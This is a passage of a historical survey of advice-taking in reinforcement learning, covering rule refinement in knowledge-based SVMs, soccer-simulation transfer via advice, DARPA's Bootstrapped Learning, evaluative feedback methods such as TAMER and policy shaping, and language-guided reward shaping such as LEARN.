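
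The idea behind the soccer passing rule takes one sentence in English, but the rule needed six conditions, including a distance of at most 14.9 metres to two parts of the goal and an angle of at least 126 degrees. Maclin and colleagues call the rule imperfect and did not adjust it during the experiments.

### Correcting the rule itself

With either method, data can overrule a bad rule, but the rule stays as the adviser wrote it. This wastes advice that is nearly right. If a coach says "shoot within 25 metres" when the right distance is 15, the learner should correct the number.

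*Refining Rules Incorporated into Knowledge-Based Support Vector Learners Via Successive Linear Programming* (Maclin, Wild and colleagues, 2007) lets the program correct a rule's thresholds. It replaces the thresholds d with d − δ and searches for the correction δ (delta) along with everything else, penalising large corrections. The constraints then contain the product of the unknowns δ and u, so the problem is no longer linear. The program therefore fixes δ and solves for the rest, then fixes u and solves for a new δ, and repeats until δ settles. Each step is an ordinary linear program. The adviser can also see from the final δ what was wrong with the rule.

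They tested this on classification rather than soccer. In an artificial task with two features between 0 and 1, an example was positive if 3f₁ − 4f₂ + 0.5 was at least 0. The bad advice used a threshold of −1 instead, so it applied to about 74% of cases rather than 50% and was wrong in nearly a third of the cases it covered. The table summarises the results over 20 runs with up to 200 training examples.

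| Learner | With good advice | With bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot refine rules, but may ignore them | Better than no advice | About the same as no advice |
| Cannot refine rules and must use them | Performed very well | Worse than no advice from 100 examples on |
| Can refine rules | Better than no advice | Soon as good as with good advice |

The learned corrections quickly approached 1, the size of the error that the researchers had introduced.

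They then returned to the 106 DNA sequences from the KBANN experiments. Following Ortega, they wrote the promoter rules as two counts, requiring at least 5 matching letters in one region and 4 in the other. The poor version of the advice required only 2 in each. The refining learner usually raised both thresholds by 2 to 3 and had the lowest error rate, though it was not significantly lower than that of learners given the original advice.

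These results cover one kind of mistake, a wrong threshold in a rule with the right features. The method cannot add a forgotten condition or reverse a backwards one, the most harmful kind of error in the KBANN tests. It also takes longer and has five settings to tune. Maclin and colleagues left the application to RoboCup for later. *Advice Refinement in Knowledge-Based SVMs*, from 2011, continued this work, aimed particularly at tasks with few labelled examples.

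### Advice from another game

All of this still required a person to write rules. In 2005 the group began to get some rules from a learner that had already mastered a related game. *Knowledge Transfer Via Advice Taking* (Torrey, Walker and colleagues, 2005) describes two ways a person can help such a system. The person can point out parallels between the games, for example that passing in keepaway corresponds to passing in BreakAway, or give an ordinary tip about the new game.

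Keepaway experience can be reused in BreakAway as preferences, which rank actions without specifying how much better one is than another. This avoids the problem with copying keepaway's Q-values, which measure how long the team keeps the ball, whereas a good attack in BreakAway ends quickly with a goal.

The first version appeared in *Using Advice to Transfer Knowledge Acquired in One Reinforcement Learning Task*, by Torrey, Walker and colleagues. For any BreakAway state, the trained keepaway formulas can estimate what each action would be worth if the game were keepaway. When the estimate for one action is higher than all the others by at least 1, the system advises the attacker to prefer the corresponding BreakAway action. The formulas and the conditions of advice are both linear, so the system can use the keepaway weights directly in a rule.

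A person had to specify which actions and features corresponded between the two tasks. Passing to the nearer teammate stayed the same, and holding the ball became moving ahead. Some keepaway features had no counterpart, so the researchers gave them constant values. For example, they placed the missing takers as far away as possible. Shooting was harder to match because keepaway has no goal. The researchers treated the nearest teammate as standing in the left side of the goal, and then in the right. If a pass to that teammate would have been the best choice, the attacker should shoot.

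This produced five pieces of advice. Over ten runs of 10,000 games, the learners with transferred advice did slightly worse than the others at first, overtook them after about 2,500 games, and finished ahead. Torrey and colleagues call the advantage modest. The advice would have been hard to check beforehand because each rule was a set of inequalities between long weighted sums.

### Rules learned in logic

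The next version, which Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues described in *Skill Acquisition Via Transfer Learning and Advice Taking* (2006), produced rules that a person could read. It used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit many positive examples and few negative ones. Unlike KBANN's rules, these can contain variables, so a single rule can describe passing to any teammate.

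The examples come from records of the old game. A state is a positive example for passing if the player passed, the teammate received the ball, and the learner's Q-value for the pass was high and at least 5% above those of the other actions. A negative example is a state in which the player did something else and passing looked clearly worse. The program collects at least 100 of each. From a version of keepaway in which four keepers could also move with the ball, it learned to pass to a teammate if

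- the teammate is more than 14 metres away,
- the angle between the teammate and the nearest taker is between 30 and 150 degrees,
- a taker is within 7 metres, and
- some player is within 11 metres.

In other words, the advice is to pass when under pressure and the lane is open. The last condition looks redundant, since a taker within 7 metres is presumably also a player within 11. A person would probably not have written it, but it does no harm.

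The system then replaces keepers with attackers and takers with defenders. The constraints cannot handle variables, so it also writes a separate rule for each teammate. RATLE's adviser had to write such rules by hand.

A second source of rules was MoveDownfield, in which attackers have 25 seconds to carry the ball across a line near the opponents' end without losing possession. They earn reward for forward movement and are penalized for backward movement. MoveDownfield has the same passing and moving actions as BreakAway but no shooting, so the system could learn when to move ahead as well as when to pass.

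Torrey and colleagues report substantially faster learning in BreakAway. They also tested imperfect and incorrect advice, and concluded that the soft constraints give some protection against bad transfer.

### What the person still supplied

The program learned one passing rule from keepaway, and the researchers supplied the rest of the advice. They added a condition to the passing rule that the teammate must be at least a metre closer to the goal, because keepaway players have no reason to prefer passing forwards. They also wrote two rules about when to shoot and one about moving ahead when more than 10 metres from the goal. When the source task was MoveDownfield, they wrote only the shooting rules.

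Later figures from Torrey and colleagues partly show how much of the gain came from these additions. In 2008 they trained BreakAway teams of three attackers against a defender and a goalie, averaging each curve over 25 runs. The table shows how long a team with each kind of help stayed significantly ahead of a team without help.

| Source of the advice | Shooting advice written by a person | Ahead until about |
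|---|---|---|
| A person only | Yes | 1,750 games |
| BreakAway with two attackers and a goalie | Apparently not needed | 1,500 games |
| MoveDownfield | Yes | 1,750 games |
| Keepaway | Yes | 2,750 games |

The first row is a single rule, to shoot at a part of the goal when it is less than 10 metres away and the goalie is more than 40 degrees off the line. By this measure, that one rule helped for as long as the rules from MoveDownfield combined with handwritten shooting advice. The keepaway rules seem to have added some benefit of their own. But the measure is crude because it shows when a difference stopped being significant, not how large it was, so a method that gave a big early lead could look no better here.

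All four advantages also disappeared as the unadvised team caught up, whereas in 2005 the advised attackers were still ahead after 25,000 games. The later learner refitted its formulas every 25 games instead of every 100 and could credit earlier actions for a goal. These changes may have made advice less necessary, although the number of players and the rewards had also changed.

The group also tried a bolder kind of transfer, in which the program learned a short plan from the old game, such as moving ahead, passing and then shooting. The new team followed this plan for its first 100 games, then learned in the usual way. The plans were in effect Lin's taught lessons, with a program as the teacher. When the source was the smaller BreakAway game, this method gave a larger head start than using rules as advice, but the advantage ended after about 1,000 games. Torrey and colleagues describe advice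 as the more cautious method, slower to take full effect but safer when the games differ.

In the 2009 chapter *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*, by Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues, a person still provides the mapping between the games and can add advice about their differences. Describing how two games correspond is probably easier than writing a strategy for the second one. But an adviser who wants a new feature, such as how much closer a teammate is to the goal, has to define it in the programming language Prolog.

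## Why hand-built advice languages fell out of use, 2007 to 2016

The survey by Najar and Chetouani gives a rough date for the decline. Its table of advice types lists seven works in which people gave a learner general rules or constraints in a formal notation, from the Hearts programs of 1981 to the soccer work of Torrey and colleagues in 2008. The table's three later entries for general instructions all use English. Of the 24 works listed under evaluative feedback, where a person only judges how good an action was, 18 date from 2009 or later. The table doesn't cover the whole field, but the contrast is probably too large to come from the selection of works alone.

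Researchers often complained about advice languages but rarely said why they stopped using them, so most explanations are inferences. The two with the most direct support are the work of building a vocabulary for each task and the burden on the person writing the rules. Deep reinforcement learning arrived too late to have started the decline, though it is probably the first explanation people think of today.

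### A new vocabulary for every task

Peter Stone had helped build the keepaway advice unit in 2004. Five years later, in *A Task Specification Language for Bootstrap Learning*, Fasel, Quinlan and Stone objected that a human expert had to recode the environment, the actions and the state features for each new experiment. They were criticizing reinforcement learning in general, including advice-taking systems, and they proposed a larger language as the remedy.

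It has fourteen commands, which can describe a whole task as well as give advice about it. The teacher specifies the simulator, the starting position, the reward, the conditions that end an episode, the available actions and the measurements that make up the state. Other commands let the learner copy a policy from an earlier lesson, or follow an existing policy except under a given condition. *AdviseAction* recommends an action under a condition, much as CLang did, and another command supplies a complete policy as advice.

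The language lets the learning algorithm determine how to use the advice, so the same line could in principle work with RATLE's compiler or the advice unit. Such a standard would have been useful to the field. In *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) still found a general lack of interoperability among methods that give a learner outside information.

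A teacher can also turn an earlier lesson into a single action. In a toy world with three blocks, one extra line gave the learner a stacking skill that worked only if all the blocks started on the table. The learner learned faster but sometimes took apart a half-built stack to use the skill.

The keepaway lesson takes 29 lines. Before the learner can use them, it needs seven actions, such as getting open for a pass, and nine predicates and functions, such as a test for whether the ball is out of bounds. Somebody has to program these sixteen items or teach them in earlier lessons. Fasel and colleagues estimate that the initial setup takes about as much effort as the usual method for a single task, and that further lessons save effort. This is the best argument against the view that hand-built languages fell out of use because they took too much effort, since the work of building a shared language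 is spread over many tasks. But few of the sixteen items would help teach a learner to stack blocks.

Writing the lessons also requires a programmer's care. In an illustrative lesson for a small grid, the reward is the number of steps since the episode began, which, taken literally, encourages the learner to stay away from the goal. A sample piece of advice suggests holding the ball when a taker is more than 50 metres away, which can't happen on the lesson's 25-metre field. The experiments used neither example, but the people who made these slips had designed the language, and one of them had introduced keepaway.

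In the keepaway demonstration, the advice was a complete hand-coded policy rather than a set of rules. The learner received 10 extra points of reward at each step where it agreed with this policy and lost 10 where it disagreed. The hand-coded policy also chose the actions at first, but its share of them fell to zero over the first 30 games. The average game soon lasted about 15 seconds, as long as under the hand-coded policy, and later up to 25 seconds. Fasel and colleagues call this among the best results reported for keepaway.

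A plain bonus like this could have kept the players following the hand-coded policy permanently. It evidently didn't, perhaps because an action that departs from the policy but prolongs the game leads to more bonuses later. But it's hard to judge the value of the advice from this result, because the learner also used a neural network with many layers and replayed its old experience, and the published curves don't include the same learner without advice. If the experiment used the field in the printed lesson, the keepers also had more room than on the usual 20-metre field.

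Fasel and colleagues planned to let people eventually give lessons in English, but left the translation from English into commands for future work. They thought it would be relatively easy, and cited the 2004 soccer work as evidence that such translation was already possible. One of their examples is an instruction to base the decision partly on the players' distances from the centre of the field. They match it to fifteen lines of the lesson, which define thirteen measurements. Eight of these are distances between players or passing angles, which the instruction doesn't mention, so a translator would have had to invent them.

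### The electronic student

The language belonged to Bootstrapped Learning, a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Oblinger's introductory slides, *Bootstrapped Learning* (2006), described ordinary machine learning as a tool for modelling problems that people only partly understand, whereas an "electronic student" would acquire abilities that its instructor already had. Nextgov's *DARPA leads new AI research* (2007) reported that SRI, a Californian research institute, was leading the first phase. As the report described it, that phase had an aim close to McCarthy's, a student that could learn from human instructors in any domain.

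The programme aimed to combine spoken language, gestures and demonstrations. However, *Curricula and Metrics to Investigate Human-Like Learning* (Beal, Robertson and Laddaga, 2009) reports that, for research purposes, teacher and student exchanged only symbolic messages in a formal intermediate language. It also reports that instructing a machine effectively still generally took a highly trained expert.

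Beal and colleagues planned a public contest for 2009 to find out how much detail a learner needed. One series of lessons would teach where a soccer ball is out of bounds. The most detailed lesson would label 50 random locations as inside or outside, and the briefest would only point to the boundary line. Most people would teach it the brief way, so a learner that needs the 50 labels, or an exact formula, would rarely get them from ordinary teaching.

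Funding ended soon afterwards. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) lists $9.1 million for Bootstrapped Learning in fiscal year 2009, $8.65 million in 2010 and nothing in 2011. By then DARPA claimed to have a single system that people could instruct in three different domains, and planned to test it in a "surprise" domain unknown to its developers.

The budget gives no reason for Bootstrapped Learning's drop to zero. A neighbouring project on machine reading also drops to zero, but a note explains that its work will continue under another budget line. Bootstrapped Learning may simply have reached its planned end, so the zero isn't evidence that DARPA considered the approach a failure.

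### What people leave out

In their survey, Najar and Chetouani argue that writing rules places a burden on users. A teacher has to understand the task, foresee different situations and know what the robot can sense and do. The teacher also needs programming skills, unless the learner understands language very well. But they also see an advantage in rules, because a teacher can give one at any time.

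Little evidence comes from advisers who weren't specialists. The most useful is in *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student* (Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues, 2011), which describes two small pilot studies. The teachers thought they were instructing a machine, but a person was secretly playing the student.

In one pilot, six teachers explained in free text how to build a wall out of coloured blocks. They mixed commands with definitions, praise and rules, such as putting the red boxes first. They also called the same object a "block", a "box" or a "cube" without explaining that these meant the same thing. A compiler with a fixed vocabulary has trouble with this kind of text, which people understand easily.

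In the other pilot, five teachers typed instructions to a small robot that had to find "treasure" by scanning purple blocks. The robot couldn't reply to two of them, and these teachers walked it through the task step by step and only occasionally stated a condition. For the other three, the robot could send stock replies such as "I didn't understand", and the teachers asked more questions and tested what it knew.

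Two people provide very little evidence, and the volunteers came from a computer science department, though they had little experience with robots. But Kaochar and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which teachers also resorted to something like programming once they noticed the student's limits.

The pilots partly support the burden explanation, since people did leave out conditions. But the free-text teachers supplied rules without any training. Perhaps people stop explaining when the listener gives no sign of understanding. The advice-taking reinforcement learners gave no such sign. They compiled whatever they received and could not ask, for example, whether a rule applied only when an opponent was near. Instructo-Soar could already question its instructor in 1995, so researchers could have made rules easier to give without abandoning them.

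### Right, wrong, or better than the other one

A person who can't write a rule can often still tell a good move from a bad one. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, relies on this. The trainer doesn't need a vocabulary or any knowledge of which features the learner uses. Najar and Chetouani explain that TAMER uses regression to predict the trainer's approval signal for each action in each state, and that Knox and Stone combined this model with ordinary rewards in 2010. Knox and Stone later found that it was better to treat the prediction as an immediate judgement of the action than to add it up over time like a reward.

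Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, went further in 2013 and treated "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. If a label is correct with probability C, and an action has Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

When C is 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94, and a single "wrong" gives 0.2. The learner multiplies these probabilities by those from its own experience, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose its experience gives passing a probability of 0.3 and holding 0.7, and the trainer has called one pass "right". The products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the probability of passing rises to 0.63. Nobody has to decide how many points of reward a "right" is worth, which had been a nuisance with both the advice unit and reward shaping.

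The tests used tiny versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, on grids five and four squares wide. The scores below are the gain in reward over a learner without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible reward.

| Labels | Game | Policy shaping | Best of three other feedback methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| After every action, always correct | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 |
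| After half the actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| After half the actions, 80% correct | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Griffith and colleagues contrast their method with transfer systems that take advice as logical rules before training, and stress that their teacher only has to say "right" or "wrong". So at least some researchers presented asking less of the teacher as an advantage. Their experiments didn't test that advantage, because a program supplied the labels. A person had first marked the best action in every state, which is far more work than writing four rules for keepaway and is feasible only in a very small game.

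The alternatives to rules also give something up:

| Signal | What the teacher does | What a rule adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Right" or "wrong" | Watches and judges | The better action, and the conditions in which it is better |
| Demonstration | Performs the task | The conditions, and guidance for situations the teacher never reached |
| Preference between two recordings | Picks the better one | The action that made the difference, and its conditions |

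A trainer's "right", like the one-off instructions of 1992, applies to a single situation. TAMER uses regression to extend it to similar states, but the feedback doesn't indicate which similarities the trainer had in mind.

Teachers seem to want a way to give advice. Najar and Chetouani describe experiments by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal in which people who could only reward or punish the learner also used the reward button to suggest what it should do next. The learner misread these signals, and it did significantly better once the teachers had a separate way to give guidance.

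Demonstrations often take the teacher more effort than instructions, because the teacher has to control the robot throughout. Some people who could describe a task can't physically demonstrate it. Learning from preferences between recordings became prominent only in 2017, with the work of Paul Christiano and colleagues, so it can't explain a decline that began almost ten years earlier.

Evaluative feedback came too early to explain the decline of hand-built advice languages by itself. Dorigo and Colombetti were already using it in 1994, so its ease of use was not new in 2009. It probably drew researchers away from rules, but only after better ways of learning from it had appeared.

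Rules occasionally came back. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticizes interactive learners for accepting advice about only the current state, and lets the user give rules that cover many states, such as "turn right if there is an obstacle on the left." It uses ripple-down rules, a method meant for people without engineering skills, in which a person corrects a rule by adding an exception to it. The conditions can also come from speech or stored cases, so the user does not have to write them in a formal language.

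### Learning from pixels

In 2013 DeepMind presented a Q-learner that played Atari video games directly from the screen image. A version published in 2015 learned 49 games. Its function approximator was a deep neural network, which forms its own features in successive layers.

Learning from pixels removed the named features that advice languages depended on. A keepaway rule can mention the distance to the nearest taker because the learner receives that distance as a number. The Atari learner received only pixels. To compile "an enemy is near", someone would first have had to write a program to find the enemy in the image. Plentiful simulated play also reduced the need for advice. The 2015 learner trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of play, so advice that saved it a few thousand short games would have made little difference.

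Deep learning didn't drive out advice languages, though it may have discouraged people from returning to them. The claim that it caused the decline is an inference, and the dates count against it. The last formal advice in the survey's table is from 2008, and the last DARPA money for Bootstrapped Learning is from 2010.

Rules remained possible when learners worked from pixels. The advice unit of 2004 evaluated its conditions separately from the learner's tiles, and a similar unit could have read positions from the game's memory while the network took the screen as input. Experience also remained slow and expensive to collect on a physical robot. Six years after the Atari results, Bignold and colleagues still cited long learning times in large environments as a reason to give learners outside information.

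### The coach competition and its people

The changes to RoboCup fit the dates much better. Akiyama, Dorer and Lau (2015) recount in *On the Progress of Soccer Simulation Leagues* that the league added the coach competition in 2001 and changed its rules frequently. Course slides from UT Austin list a new scoring metric and a limit on the time for studying recordings among the changes for 2004. In 2005 the task changed from providing a good strategy to recognising the opponent's.

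UT Austin Villa, the Texas team, explains that the organisers stopped judging coaches by how well their teams played. A coach could now win without giving useful advice. The Texas coach won that year's competition in Osaka, and the contest seems to have ended after 2006. CLang had been unusual because people outside the group studying advice used it, and the competition had given them a reason to write good advice.

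The change probably mattered less to the research than the dates suggest. Mooney's group kept translating English into CLang until 2009, using statements from the 2003 competition. The Wisconsin group had its own notation and never depended on the competition. Akiyama and colleagues expected the coach language to be updated as online coaches improved, so the league had not formally given it up.

The careers of the Texas researchers don't suggest an abrupt change either. Stone, Gregory Kuhlmann and Knox made up the winning team of 2005. In 2009, Stone published both TAMER, with Knox, and the Bootstrapped Learning language, with Fasel and Quinlan. The teacher gave a simple signal in TAMER but wrote a 29-line program in the Bootstrapped Learning language. Stone was evidently trying several ways for people to teach a learner, and evaluative feedback was the one that grew.

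### Advice about the reward itself

Shavlik kept working on advice but applied it to a different problem. In 2013 Gautam Kunapuli, Phillip Odom, Shavlik and Sriraam Natarajan added advice to inverse reinforcement learning. In this setting the program isn't given the reward and infers it from demonstrations, by searching for a reward function that makes the demonstrator's choices the best available.

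Many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, and the demonstrator's mistakes can point to the wrong reward. Kunapuli and colleagues therefore let an expert also state preferences between states or actions, much as the Wisconsin group had done in BreakAway. The program uses these preferences to help choose among reward functions.

Suppose the recordings show a soccer player who never fouls because no occasion arose. The recordings would fit equally well whether the penalty for a foul was zero or 100 points. If the coach adds that losing the ball is better than fouling, that advice is evidence against reward functions that penalize a foul less than a lost ball.

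Kunapuli and colleagues tested the method in several domains and reported that small amounts of well-chosen advice let the program learn from noisy demonstrations, and from far fewer demonstrations than it needed without advice. Najar and Chetouani describe a related 2011 system, by Manuel Lopes and others, which inferred the task from judgements and corrections instead of stated preferences.

The expert still had to express the advice in terms the program could represent, so the vocabulary problem remained. But the method suits advice about what people want, such as "don't foul anyone". Earlier learners could treat such advice only as a guess about where the reward lay, whereas inverse reinforcement learning treats it as evidence about what the reward should be. There is no game score that could overrule the advice, though repeated fouling in the demonstrations still could.

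## Learned interpreters and language models, 2016 to 2026

To use an advice language, people had to design its vocabulary, translate each idea into it, and decide how a compiled rule would affect the learner. After 2016, researchers gave some of these jobs to trained programs and eliminated others. They began with a rule's condition, which untrained teachers tend to leave out.

### Advice without an "if"

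In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (2017), Krening, Harrison and colleagues asked five people to explain how to play a Mario Bros. video game. The participants talked about objects and what to do about them, and none gave a distance, a speed or any other number.

Object-focused advice, which Krening and several of the same colleagues had introduced in 2016, fits this habit. It pairs a type of object with an action, such as a coin with jumping to the right, and leaves the learner to learn where the pairing works. The learner keeps a separate table of Q-values for each type of object, with entries for the object's position relative to Mario. The program makes Mario take the advised action the first few times a coin appears in a given position (for example, the first 25), then relies on experience alone.

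To force the action, the program adds an artificial value of 2,000, far more than any real reward. A warning adds −2,000. If several objects are in view, it sums the values for each action. Krening and colleagues give the example of a coin and an enemy together, with advice to walk right for coins and jump right for enemies, and warnings not to walk left near coins or right into enemies:

| Action | Coin | Enemy | Total at first | Total after learning |
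|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump right | 0 | +2,000 | 2,000 | 60 |
| Walk right | +2,000 | −2,000 | 0 | −40 |
| Walk left | −2,000 | 0 | −2,000 | −1 |

At first the learner gives every warning the same weight. With practice, it learns that running into an enemy is much worse than missing a coin, so it comes to rate walking left above walking right. Without the warning about enemies, walking right and jumping right would tie at 2,000, the same deadlock that the hold and quadrant rules produced in keepaway.

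The artificial values affect only which actions the learner tries. They never enter the Q-learning update, so later experience doesn't have to cancel a bonus left by bad advice. Krening and colleagues tested this with deliberately harmful advice, which the RATLE and keepaway experiments did not include. At chasms, the learner given this advice soon did as well as one without advice. Mediocre advice could be harder to overcome. When a coin was above Mario and to his right, a passable action received positive values, and the learner was slow to find the few better actions.

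After 400 trials, the learner with the best participant's advice fell into 16% of the chasms it met, compared with 34% for the learner without advice. The researchers identified the best advice from the results, so the typical gain was presumably smaller.

The participants explained the game three times, first freely, then in answer to a prompt that asked for one action per object, and finally on a form with lists of objects and actions. The prompt raised the number of usable sentences from 19 to 27, but nearly all of them now recommended jumping, which Krening and colleagues attribute to the mental effort of fitting spoken answers to a format. Mario eventually loses if he only jumps on the spot. Nobody mentioned chasms in the free explanations, though they killed Mario more often than anything else, but everybody covered them on the form.

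The learners trained on the answers from the form, which was in effect a small advice language with pictures. They received no free-form English.

The researchers did test one step of the translation. They used sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive or negative, to separate advice from warnings. The software had learned from film reviews, so it mistook "There are holes in the ground you should jump over" for a warning. After the researchers added a second check that looked at each clause, the program sorted 83% of the free sentences and 86% of the prompted ones correctly. But only 4 of the 44 prompted sentences were warnings, so a program that called everything advice would have scored 91% on the prompted ones.

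### One word, five steps

Samantha Krening and Karen Feigh simplified the teacher's job further. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, when the teacher says "right", the agent immediately goes right and keeps going for a fixed number of steps. The agent also stores "right" for the states it passes through and repeats the action whenever it returns to them. In all other states, it uses ordinary reinforcement learning.

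In simulation, the agent had to find an injured person near a radiation leak and bring them to the exit. The words "down" and "right", each applied for five steps, led it along the shortest path, which ran beside the radiation. It finished in 10 steps and earned a reward of 102 in every game. Four words led it around the radiation in 12 steps, for a reward of 100.

The agent follows stored advice until the teacher replaces it. Krening and Feigh chose this design because they wanted people to be able to decide how the agent does the task as well as how fast it learns. A learner that could overrule its advice would probably have returned to the shorter path for those 2 points. The teacher's words are closer to orders than to advice, which suits an instruction like "don't foul anyone", but the teacher has to notice mistakes. When a simulated teacher gave directions only 20% of the time, at random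 moments, the agent stored some of them for squares next to walls and kept walking into the walls for many games.

The 2019 user study had 24 participants, aged 18 to 62. Each trained the Newtonian agent and a policy-shaping agent, which learned from praise and criticism by the method of Griffith and colleagues. About half, chosen at random, used the Newtonian agent first. Participants rated the Newtonian agent less frustrating (p = 0.005), more intelligent (p < 0.001) and clearer in how it used their instructions (p < 0.001). They also finished training it sooner, and it earned more reward. The number of instructions they gave did not differ significantly between the agents.

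The comparison gave the Newtonian agent one advantage, because its teachers used only the words "up", "down", "left" and "right", while the policy-shaping agent's teachers praised and criticised in their own words, which a sentiment filter had to interpret. Some of the frustration may have come from the filter. Still, ordinary people advised a reinforcement learner aloud and watched it respond, which none of the advice-language experiments had tried.

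### Learning what advice means

Advice limited to four words hardly needs translation, but the CLang parsers, which handled richer English, required a formal translation of every training sentence. The next group of systems avoided this by learning to connect language with gameplay.

Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2018), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, added neural machine translation to policy shaping. They aimed to use language to carry guidance over to versions of the game Frogger that the learner had not seen before. They report that their method outperformed both Q-learning and ordinary policy shaping.

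Tasmia Tasrin and colleagues extended policy shaping in a similar direction in 2021, using three neural networks. One learns from the reward, one writes advice for each new situation, and one chooses an action based on that advice. People contribute only before the program starts to play, so during play it in a sense advises itself.

Advice distillation, also from 2021, first teaches the learner to take advice. The learner practises tasks with both a reward and simple hints, such as which way to go, and learns what the hints mean because following them increases its reward. A coach then uses the hints to guide it through a new task. Finally, the learner trains on its own coached attempts until it can do the task without hints. In puzzles, navigation and simulated walking, this took much less human supervision than ordinary reinforcement learning, and often less than learning from demonstrations.

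Advice distillation, like Noelle and Cottrell's network in the 1990s, requires someone to provide many practice tasks before the coaching can begin. Its hints are structured signals, so it avoids most of the difficulty of interpreting English.

### Scoring play against a sentence

Ten years after his group's last CLang parser, Raymond Mooney worked on a system that used no formal language. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) describes LEARN, the LanguagE-Action Reward Network, which gives a learner extra reward when its actions fit an English sentence.

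*Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa, uses English commands to guide a learner through Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with ladders, keys and moving skulls that is notoriously hard for reinforcement learners. They report that a standard deep learner still scored 0 after more than 200 million frames. The first reward comes only when the player reaches a key, and falling from a platform or touching the skull on the way is fatal. To use English commands, Kaplan and colleagues had to write software that recognised the game's objects in the image, so programmers again supplied the vocabulary.

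To collect English descriptions for LEARN, Goyal and colleagues cut 20 recordings of human play into 2,708 three-second clips and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to describe them. The workers had to imagine a friend playing and write what they would tell the friend to do. The researchers removed useless answers such as "Good game!", which left 6,870 descriptions. They did not correct mistakes such as "ladder dwon and running this away".

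LEARN reduces a stretch of play to 18 fractions, one for each joystick action, and doesn't use the screen images. If the player pressed "down" in 4 of 10 steps, the fraction for "down" is 0.4. A neural network receives these fractions together with a sentence and estimates the probability that they belong together. The training set had 160,000 pairs. In the positive examples, the sentence described the same recording as the fractions. In the negative ones, the researchers swapped in another sentence or made up the fractions. The network never received the names of the actions, so it had to learn from these pairs which of the 18 numbers goes with the word "left".

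During play, the potential is the probability that the actions and the sentence are related minus the probability that they are not. The extra reward is, as usual, the discounted new potential minus the old one.

If the advice is "climb down the ladder" and 4 of the player's first 10 actions were "down", the network might estimate a 0.6 probability that the actions match the advice. The potential is this probability minus the probability of no match, or 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Another press of "down" raises the fraction of "down" actions from 0.40 to 0.45. If the probability of a match rises to 0.65, the potential becomes 0.3, and with γ at 0.99 the player earns 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.097. If the player presses "right" instead, the fraction falls to 0.36. If the probability of a match then falls to 0.57, the potential becomes 0.14 and the player loses about 0.06. The player gets this feedback immediately,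 whereas the game's own reward may be hundreds of steps away.

The fractions cover all the actions so far, so the response weakens as the episode goes on. After 100 steps, one more press of "down" raises a fraction of 0.4 by only 0.006, compared with 0.055 after ten steps.

The extra reward comes from a potential, so by the 1999 theorem a misunderstood sentence should not change which policy is best. But the potential depends on past actions, which the game's state does not record. Goyal and colleagues therefore prove that the original best policy remains optimal when the action counts are added to the state. In their proof, they do not discuss the potential at the end of an episode, which should be zero.

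### What the sentences were worth

Goyal and colleagues set 15 tasks, each with a fixed start, a fixed goal and a reward of 1 for reaching it. For each task, three workers each wrote a sentence describing a route. The learner saw the game and one of the sentences, but not the route. Goyal and colleagues did ten runs with each sentence and ten without any, and each run lasted 500,000 steps.

On average, learners with a sentence reached the goal 1,529 times and learners without one 903 times. The paper reports this as a 60% improvement, but the two figures give an increase of 69%. Learners with a sentence needed about 358,000 steps to reach the others' final total. These averages depend mostly on the easy tasks, where successes are common, so the results for individual tasks are better evidence. The sentences significantly sped up learning in 11 of the 15 tasks and slowed it in one. The final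 policies were significantly better in 8 tasks and worse in none.

How much a sentence helped learning depended partly on its wording. In one task, two workers mentioned going left and then down the ladder, and both sentences helped. The third wrote only "move to the left and go under the skulls". LEARN then discouraged pressing "down", which the player needed for the ladder, and the sentence made no significant difference.

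LEARN failed on a task with sentences like "Jump once then down". Its rewards for this sentence rose about as much with presses of "left" as with presses of "down", and hardly at all with the plain "jump" action. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the network couldn't tell the jump actions apart because people say "jump" for jumping straight up, left or right, and players often combine jumping with a direction.

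The researchers also added random noise to the potential on one task, and the learner still beat the one without language. They present this as a sign of robustness, but it also makes it less clear how much the exact content of a sentence matters. A comparison with deliberately irrelevant sentences would have helped to settle this.

### LEARN beside the soccer translator

The 2004 project by Kuhlmann and colleagues had the same aim, and the two systems divide the work quite differently:

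| | Soccer, 2004 | LEARN, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the English | Annotators who paraphrased CLang | Paid workers who watched the game |
| Output of the translator | A CLang rule | The probability that the play fits the sentence |
| Effect on the learner | 2 points added to a Q-value | Reward from a potential |
| Conditions, such as a distance | Part of the rule | None |
| English and learner in one experiment | No | Yes |

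The last row shows an advance. Learners usually learned faster when given a sentence written by a stranger, without anyone translating it for them.

But LEARN matches advice only against actions, so it cannot tie advice to a situation as CLang could. "If no opponent is near, hold the ball" could at most encourage holding the ball all the time. LEARN cannot use "avoid the skulls" either, as Goyal and colleagues point out, because its input doesn't include the skulls' positions. Nor can it distinguish "jump, then climb down" from the reverse, since the fractions don't record order. It works on these 15 tasks probably because each has one route and the player can do only one thing with most objects. In soccer, the right action changes from moment to moment, so advice that cannot be tied to a situation would be much less useful.

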